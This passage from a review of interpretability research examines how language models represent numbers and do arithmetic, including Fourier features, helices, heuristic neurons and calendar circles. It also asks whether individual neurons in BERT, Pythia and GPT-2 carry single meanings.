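| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing slow waves from the MLP layers typically made the model wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right, while removing fast waves from the attention layers made it wrong by less than 6. This is good causal evidence for two partly separate processes, but weaker evidence for the particular periods, because the filter removed every fast wave and not just the prominent ones.

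The experiment also used a model with extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues found similar periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which had seen only four worked examples in the prompt, but did not apply the filtering to these models. Most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93 percent for GPT-J and 73 percent for Phi-2), as were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This pattern is consistent with a separate process for the last digit, but also with forgetting to carry a one, as a person might. Prominent waves in the number embeddings are not conclusive evidence either. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that had these waves even though a linear probe could not recover the corresponding remainders.

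*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar split in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, the second path works like a lookup table. A feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. Suppose, for illustration, that the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The result can therefore be exact even if the estimate is a few units off.

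### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent a number with one shape that encodes both its last digit and its size. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which added two numbers from 0 to 99 with 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent accuracy respectively. They approximated the activations for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors. One vector is multiplied by *a* itself, and the other eight by the cosines and sines of *a* at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call this combination of four circles and a line a generalised helix.

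The sum 36 + 59 shows what the circles contribute.

| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

If the model scored each possible answer by adding one cosine per circle with equal weights, as in the small networks, the correct answer, 95, would score 4.00, while 85 and 105 would score 3.81. No number ending in a digit other than 5 would score above 1.49. The most likely mistakes would therefore be off by exactly 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that over 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by that amount. 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model needs the straight line or something else to tell them apart.

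#### Testing the fit

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit does not show that it does. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum, then on a second sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activations at the first number's token and measured how much the logit of the first sum's answer rose. The table gives the rise at the layer where each replacement worked best.

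| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations from the first sum | 8.34 |
| Helix fit | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86 percent of the effect of the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable vectors does not by itself explain the result. The helix is less complete for some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66 percent of the effect, less than the principal components did.

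The researchers also asked why a model would use circles when numbers lie naturally on a line. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line explained 99.7 percent of the variance, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time. On a line, a tiny error in position can turn 95 into 94, but those numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

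Lee and colleagues count the helix, like the weekday circles, as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. As with the circles, the objection applies only to the number as a whole. Each cosine and sine still has its own direction, and the patching shows that later layers use these components.

#### From two helices to their sum

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. In patching experiments, a helix for the sum described the last token's activations better at some layers than 27 principal components did.

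Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, whose role is disputed even in small networks. I think their evidence supports a less specific conclusion. The Clock is defined by how it multiplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers, and they could not isolate that step. Several methods could produce a helix for the sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum's helix also recovered less of the effect than in the other two models. They suspect that this model uses additional methods, because its neurons work differently.

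The choice of circles is also uncertain. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention earlier work that models numbers as circles in base 10. If each decimal digit had its own circle, 30 to 39 would share one position on the tens circle, and 40 would jump to the next. On a circle of period 100, each number is a small step from the last. Errors of exactly 10 fit both descriptions, and the researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They found some support for gradual steps. When they fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, those numbers still landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

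### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

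Patching first showed which parts of Llama-3-8B matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards promote the answer. Keeping about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each of these layers preserved most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two inputs, for example by firing when the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score.

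The researchers listed such rules and used a program to match them to neurons. A neuron matched a rule if the inputs that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent matched at least one rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the questions it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other questions fell less. The remaining accuracy is consistent with each answer depending on several rules.

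The rules are also unreliable. A neuron that usually fires when the first number is even might not fire for 226. The researchers expected to find fewer relevant neurons on questions the model got wrong, but they found slightly more. Those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

#### How far the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues think Fourier features are only part of the explanation, because the models also use many other features and rules. Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that fires whenever the answer ends in 5 can be described as following a rule or as having a wave-like activation with period 10. A neuron that fires for answers between 150 and 180 can likewise be described using slower waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of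 the questions. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves and straight lines preserved about three quarters of the performance.

Finding rules in single neurons can't rule out an algorithm. The neurons of a small modular addition network would also look like a bag of heuristics if examined one at a time, but together they compute the sum.

The accounts conflict over whether the neurons work together. If they read and write shared circles, changing a number's position on a circle should affect all of them consistently. If each has learned its own rule, the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 may have nothing in common, even though both sums end in 5. The removal experiments do not settle this, because a model with several circles could also keep working after one is removed.

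The accounts also differ on how arithmetic develops during training. In the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Fourier algorithm replaced memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues found no such replacement in Pythia-6.9B. Its rules accumulated gradually, and removing those relevant to a question reduced accuracy at every stage they examined. They started with the version saved at training step 23,000, the earliest that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier transition.

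### Days and months on circles

Days of the week and months repeat in a cycle, so counting through them is the closest thing in ordinary text to modular addition. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of both in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed.

A two-dimensional pattern may be just two separate features plotted together, so the researchers checked whether the circles were irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or if it is a mixture, in which some points lie in a lower-dimensional space and the rest lie elsewhere. For example, a feature that gives each breed of dog its own axis is a mixture.

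Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close they come. For independence, they looked for the rotation at which knowing one coordinate reveals the least about the other, and for mixtures, the thin band containing the most points. They ranked 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 by a combination of the two scores. The circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

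#### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

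The researchers trained a linear probe to read a day's position on the circle from the activations at its token. To turn Monday into Thursday, they set that position to Thursday's and replaced the rest of the activations with their average over all the questions. For a question about two days later, this should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the edit shifted the scores almost as much as replacing all the activations with those from a Thursday question. When they tried other points in the circle's plane in Mistral 7B, the point's angle largely determined which day the model favoured.

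This is good evidence that later layers read the starting day from the circle. But the intervention changes only the input to the calculation, so it would have the same effect whether the model rotated the circle by two steps, looked up the answer in a table or converted the day to a number.

#### Seven days or a continuous week

Engels and colleagues also found that in Mistral 7B, adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its position on the circle slightly towards the previous or next day. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states.

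In Llama, stating a time of day moved a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day up to halfway towards its neighbour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but mostly in another direction.

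They also tried sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday but sometimes on Tuesday. The activations mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved closer to the centre as the sentence became less certain. In one set of sentences, the activations were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely.

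This resembles the scaling test of linearity, with each day as a direction and confidence as its strength. It makes a description with seven overlapping directions more attractive here than for the modular addition network, where the circle explained how the network adds. It also weakens the case that the feature is irreducible. Seven exact points would count as a mixture under a literal reading of the definition, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. Gupta and colleagues warn that other circles may be different because days are inherently discrete.

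### August plus six is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating the circle of days or months. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

Researchers searched each layer for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between questions to change the model's answer predictably. For example, replacing the representation of April in "two months after April" with that of October from "six months after October" should make the model answer December. At the last token, such swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18 and much less often just after it. Swaps of the answer began to work at the same point, so this layer must combine the month and the offset. Yet probes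 found no reliable circular representation of the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

The researchers then swapped activations between kinds of question. When they copied the activations for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition question, the model tended to answer 14. These swaps worked more than 60 percent of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as successes. Such errors are understandable because 14 and 114 have the same positions on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

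These swaps are the best evidence that the model does not add months by rotating the month circle. On that circle, 3 and 15 would both be March, but the swaps gave different numbers for them. The swaps also explain some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could compute 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

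This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day or month at its own token, before the addition. A model can read a month from a circle of twelve and then add on circles suited to base 10. However, the conclusion about addition comes from one model, and the researchers did not work out how that model converts 14 to February.

#### Rules that write to circles

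Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of its MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The same neurons, or a subset of them, also accounted for most of the layer's contribution on problems with months, weekdays and hours. They form groups that fire with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to directions with the same period.

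One of these neurons shows how the two accounts of arithmetic can fit together. In Llama, each MLP neuron multiplies two values. For questions about hours, one of this neuron's values is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is therefore high for one of the combinations whose sum leaves a remainder of 1. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a heuristic. The neuron also writes to a circle of period 5, where its output and those of the other neurons in its group add up to a vector that points to the right remainder.

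*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes 6 + 8 as a set of smaller sums solved in parallel, one for each circle. This description fits the neurons better than a list of independent rules does, because the neurons share the directions they write to. Each Llama neuron multiplies two values, which gives the model a direct way to combine the two numbers, whereas the small networks had to approximate multiplication with ReLUs or attention. For plain addition, though, both values in each neuron respond to both numbers, which makes the neurons harder to describe as simple rules.

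The researchers also changed the sum directly by moving it to new positions on the circles. They found the directions for these changes with probes trained only on plain addition, but the changes also worked on problems about months, weekdays and hours. This supports the claim that the tasks share one mechanism. However, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about the answer.

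### How much carried over from small networks

Like the small network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, several language models represent numbers with periodic codes, along directions for cosines and sines. Changing the information in these directions changes the answer, so the codes keep some of the causal role they had in the small network. But researchers have not found a complete algorithm in a language model. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a handful of waves explained nearly all the variance in the logits, and no study of a language model comes close to this. The detailed accounts cover only parts of the computation and leave out important steps, such as how GPT-J combines two helices.

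In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show that the circles are an incomplete explanation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about dates up to 95 months ahead, and it answered 36.3 percent of the questions correctly. Training a small set of additional weights on the correct answers raised accuracy to 71.9 percent. Training them instead to make the number circles for the month and the offset more regular, without any correct answers, raised it to 73.3 percent.

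This shows that the circles are closely connected to the model's ability to add. But when the researchers copied just the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3 percent, and copying a random subspace of the same size had a similarly negligible effect, so training must also have improved something outside the circles. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most, but they chose those directions without knowing what they represent.

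It is also unclear how far these findings apply to other models. The models in the helix and heuristics studies have a single token for each number up to several hundred. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs extra steps to combine them. Even the 2026 studies mostly use Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model far less capable than current ones, and larger models may have learned other methods.

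## When pretraining makes periodic number features linearly readable

Studying a finished language model can reveal periodic features but not what caused them, so Fu and colleagues trained their own models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They varied the architecture, the data or the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) and kept the rest as similar as they could.

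They took two measurements on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token. The first is the Fourier spectrum, which splits the embeddings into waves along the number line. A spike at period 10 means waves repeating every ten numbers are larger than waves with neighbouring periods. The second is a linear probe that predicts a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit.

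The researchers tested the probe on numbers it had not been trained on. This matters because a probe with 1,024 dimensions could fit almost any labelling of 1,000 numbers. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect predictions. At T = 10, a kappa of 85 means the probe gets about 87 percent of last digits right.

### Spikes without readable remainders

Every pretrained model examined, including transformers, recurrent models and older word embeddings, had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often than nearby ones. The probe scores varied much more.

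| System | Score at T = 2 | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent model | Near chance | Near chance |
| List of number frequencies | Near chance | Near chance |

The LSTM's spectrum had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's. It also closely resembled the frequency list's spectrum, so the LSTM's embeddings may contain little information about a number except how common it is.

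The comparison is imperfectly matched because the LSTM had only 232 million parameters and was trained with the AdamW optimiser, while the two high-scoring models were trained with Muon. But a Transformer trained with AdamW still scored 72 at T = 10, and an LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better or worse. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's scores to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. The architecture therefore seems to be the main cause. The optimiser had a smaller effect that varied by model. Muon gave better scores for the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet, and AdamW for Mamba-2, another linear recurrent model.

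The Transformer's scores also show how much linear readability depends on how the feature is defined. It scored 85 at T = 10 but only 64 at T = 5, which corresponds to 71 percent accuracy. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so merging the answers of the T = 10 probe would give at least 87 percent accuracy at T = 5. A single five-way linear probe therefore recovers the remainder less well than the merged ten-way probe would.

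### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary for reading remainders but not sufficient. Numbers with the same remainder when divided by T form a class. The total power at period T, including faster waves that also repeat every T numbers, depends only on how far apart the classes' average embeddings are. If the averages are equal, this power is zero and a fitted logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, does no better than guessing. If the averages differ, the power is above zero, but the probe may still fail because the embeddings of individual numbers can lie far from their class average.

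Suppose one entry of the embedding averages 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, with random noise around each average that has a standard deviation of 10. The spectrum combines all 1,000 numbers, so most of the noise averages out. The power at period 2 is about 11 times the typical power at other periods, which makes a clear spike. Yet the best threshold for classifying individual numbers as even or odd, which is zero, is right for only 54 percent of them.

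The proof uses an example without randomness, placing each number on a line at its last digit plus B times the number of tens, so 374 is at 4 + 37B. If B is 0.001, all numbers ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.1, and a linear probe separates the ten classes easily. If B is 20, the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches with one label each, so it gets at most 10.9 percent right. The class averages are equally far apart in both cases, so the power at period 10 is the same. However, a large B also raises the power at neighbouring periods until the spike no longer stands out. The proof therefore concerns total power, and the LSTM is better evidence that visible spikes can mislead in practice.

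In the LSTM, the classes spread much further in some directions than in others, which obscured the periodic signal. Along the direction that best separated last digits, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was about a hundredth of that in the Transformer.

### What models learn from the text

To find out which information in the text makes remainders readable, the researchers removed one kind at a time and trained a new Transformer each time. They separated numbers from one another or shortened the context by restricting which tokens the model could attend to, leaving the text unchanged. In the other two conditions, they replaced the numbers.

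| Change | What the model can no longer learn from | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing removed | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Some relations between numbers | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | Most relations between numbers | 53 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | All relations between numbers | 45 |
| Context of 64 tokens | Distant text | 72 |
| Context of 2 tokens | Everything but the neighbouring token | 41 |
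| Numbers swapped for sequences from other documents | The link between numbers and the surrounding text | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random, with the usual frequencies | Everything except how common each number is | Near chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in all these conditions. How often numbers appear is therefore enough to produce the spikes, while whether remainders are linearly readable depends on several sources of information that can partly substitute for one another. During ordinary training, both the spikes and the probe scores rose smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

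The researchers also tested whether models with readable remainders learn addition faster. They trained the original model and the one with randomly redrawn numbers on 6-digit and 9-digit sums, and the original learned much faster. This is only weak evidence that the remainders themselves help, because redrawing the numbers also destroyed everything else the model could have learned about them.

In eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the scores at T = 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. At T = 7, only the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, scored high, at 84. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B counts weekdays using base-10 addition. They also found that this model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24.

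Other probing studies have broadly similar results. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe built from waves identified numbers from their embeddings almost perfectly in several models, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that such probes also work well on the internal layers of six models.

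### Learning the periods from addition

Models trained only on addition can also develop linearly readable remainders, depending on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Adding 700 and 600 within one token gives 300 and a carry, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. With either optimiser, the embeddings developed sharp spikes and scored nearly perfectly at T = 2, 5 and 10.

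When every number and sum fitted into one token, nothing wrapped around. The spectra then varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the scores stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model learned to generalise with one seed but not with another. The same contrast appeared when the researchers trained on 6-digit sums and changed only the tokenizer, so the number of digits does not explain it.

The number base also matters. Training in base 15 made remainders readable at T = 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced only irregular peaks and chance-level scores. Fu and colleagues suggest that bases 10 and 15 help because each is a product of two different primes, which lets the model split the problem into smaller remainders, while 16 is a power of 2.

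A low score doesn't rule out other linear features, since the probes test only for particular remainders. The small networks trained on addition modulo 113 would probably fail the same test, even though their cosines and sines are linearly readable.

### Circles from word co-occurrence

Statistics of the training text may also explain why language models represent months in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months appear near each other, relative to chance, depends mostly on the time between them. The table of these associations is therefore roughly circulant (each row is a shifted copy of the one before), like the matrices that kernel machines learned for modular addition.

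For a smaller example, suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 4 with itself, 2 with each neighbouring season and 1 with the opposite season. Applying this table to the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) multiplies it by 3, and the same is true of (0, 1, 0, −1). The faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) is multiplied by 1. Word-embedding methods compress the table by keeping the patterns with the largest multipliers. Apart from the pattern that is the same for every season, these are the two slow waves. Using their values as coordinates puts winter, spring, summer and autumn at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in order around a circle.

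Karkada and colleagues proved the general version for word embeddings and found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The faster waves have smaller but nonzero multipliers, so the circle should also bend into further dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) saw such bends in the month and weekday loops of Mistral 7B. They suggest bending is useful because it lets later layers compute more functions with weighted sums. On Karkada and colleagues' account, the bends would appear even if no later layer used them.

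The circle does not depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues set all associations between months to zero, the Wikipedia embeddings still arranged them in order around a circle. Other words carry the same seasonal information. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" appears more often with August. A table with just the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but number words did not work.

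Linear readability can also come from co-occurrence alone. A linear probe can recover the year from the Wikipedia embeddings of numbers such as 1935, even though their model has no later layers that could calculate with dates.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, distinguish circles that reflect co-occurrence from circles that a network needs for its task. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which words appear in a passage. The months formed a circle, which disappeared when the autoencoder had enough dimensions to give each month its own direction. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so co-occurrence can't explain the circle. As in the earlier ablations, the network needed its key cosine and sine directions, and removing them reduced accuracy to 3 percent.

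Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the shape formed by a set of features matches how those features co-occur in the data. This check works well for artificial tasks but is less decisive for language models, which could learn a circle of months from the text and then use it to answer questions.

### Which earlier conclusions hold

Fu and colleagues cite both the reverse-engineered modular addition network and the study of addition in GPT-2-XL as work that inferred modular structure from spectra. This is only partly fair, because Nanda and colleagues called the periodic patterns in their small modular addition network "suggestive evidence" and also supported their conclusion with the output weights and ablations. But their network does illustrate the problem with relying on spectra, since it made little use of one of the six frequencies in its embedding.

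Spectra from small networks are also stronger evidence than a spike in a language model's spectrum, because when a few waves make up nearly all of an embedding's size, there is little else to obscure them. But even then, the spectrum does not show that the network computes with the waves. The periodic network that only memorised its training questions is a counterexample.

For pretrained language models, spikes in the number embeddings are now poor evidence of a usable feature. Zhou and colleagues found them in many models, but their claim that GPT-2-XL adds with fast and slow waves still has support because they also tested the effect of filtering those waves out. When they trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it developed no Fourier features and was less accurate, but with pretrained embeddings it reached perfect test accuracy. The pretrained embeddings therefore contain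 something useful for addition, but replacing the entire embeddings doesn't show whether the waves caused the improvement. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tested this more directly by adjusting imprecise embeddings to fit the wave pattern more closely, which improved accuracy on arithmetic.

The month and weekday circles in GPT-2 are weak evidence of a feature used for calculation, because GPT-2 could hardly answer calendar questions and co-occurrence could have produced the circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing a day's position on the circle changed the answer, so the claim that these models read the day from the circle still holds. The evidence from swaps between calendar questions and plain sums in Llama-3.1-8B also doesn't depend on the shape of any circle.

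Claims of universality also need more care. Many language models may have the same periodic features only because they were trained on similar text. The LSTM also shows that models with the same spikes can differ in whether a later layer could read a number's last digit with a weighted sum.

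## Whether single neurons in language models carry single meanings

Much of the evidence that neurons in image networks have meanings came from looking at the images that activate them most. The same method gave misleading results in an early test on a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a 2018 model that turns sentences into vectors. They then read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron.

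Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection of text, but the meaning changed from one collection to another. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. On average, the neurons in the study showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

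Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators read sets of sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. As with Szegedy and colleagues' images, the inputs furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, which explains why the pattern changes between collections.

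This is a good reason to distrust top examples but weak evidence about neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence. Like the residual stream, this vector has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. The neurons inside an MLP layer are more comparable to those in image networks.

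### Dedicated and shared neurons in Pythia

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined MLP neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested over 100 features using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons. If a probe can detect a feature with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature.

The best candidates for neurons with a single meaning were those that responded to the kind of text the model was reading. One fired on French, and another fired on the keyword "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised its loss on French text by 8 percent on average and hardly changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent, perhaps because a model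 with about 524,000 neurons has other ways to recognise French.

Gurnee and colleagues thought that these neurons were monosemantic but that this was extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in other text, and the code neurons often did not fire in comments. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, scoring above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles. Section titles were so rare among the other tokens that they barely affected the score.

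The researchers got a different result when they looked for neurons that detect 21 compound phrases, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many neurons appeared to detect a compound almost perfectly on the test data, but in a larger body of text they fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

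The researchers found three neurons in one layer that each respond more to the phrase "social security" than to either word alone. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these other phrases mostly differ between neurons. Adding the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. The sum is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, so "social security" is a linear feature that no single neuron represents, like the car feature spread across InceptionV1's dog neurons.

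However, a feature that needs several neurons is not always in superposition. A probe for athletes might add up separate neurons for football players, basketball players and so on, each with its own clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is hard to distinguish from superposition with sparse probes.

#### Why text may need more superposition than images

Phrases are well suited to superposition because there are so many of them and they exclude one another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. Most never occur, but the common ones could still far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, so features for different phrases of this length are never active together. Whether a text is French, by contrast, matters at almost every token, which may justify giving it a whole neuron.

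The weights fit this explanation. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, which a toy network needs in order to suppress false readings from overlapping features. Many neurons in these layers seem to combine tokens into phrases.

The early layers of image networks have a less obvious need for superposition than language models do, since a modest number of edge and curve detectors can cover every orientation. But the difference is one of degree, since InceptionV1 also has many polysemantic neurons. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare image and text models using the same measure of superposition.

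If text models do use more superposition, monosemantic neurons are a less representative sample of their features. A neuron for French is still good evidence that French is a linear feature. But in the toy models, only the most important features had their own neurons, and only when features were active often enough. Neurons like the one for French are therefore weak evidence of how a model represents its many rarer features. Examples such as "social security" are more relevant, because they show that a rare feature without its own neuron can still be linear.

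### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

If a neuron corresponds to a natural feature of text, we might expect other models to develop a similar neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other models across 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layers, and called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

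By this standard, 1.23 percent of neurons were universal in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16 percent in the small one. A similar test on a small Pythia model gave 1.26 percent.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a single letter (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron), and others to a comma in the previous token or to places in Canada or Japan. Like the curve detector 3b:379, they usually had negative values before the activation function and occasionally had large positive ones. The other neurons' values roughly followed a bell curve, as one would expect if many unrelated features contributed to each neuron.

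Some neurons had a clear function without detecting any obvious feature of the input. One in the last layer hardly changed the order of the model's predictions, but when the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the model became less certain about the next token. The neuron lengthens the final vector, which the model then scales back to a standard size, and this scaling shrinks the differences between the logits. Studying only the inputs that activate such a neuron would miss its effect on the model's certainty.

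The paper concludes that single neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The low percentages alone do not establish this. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, and a neuron can have a single meaning even if no other model has a copy of it. The small networks trained on rearrangements also learned different features from run to run. Universal neurons can be important even though they are rare. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of them remain universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly increases the model's loss.

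### Learning directions instead of inspecting neurons

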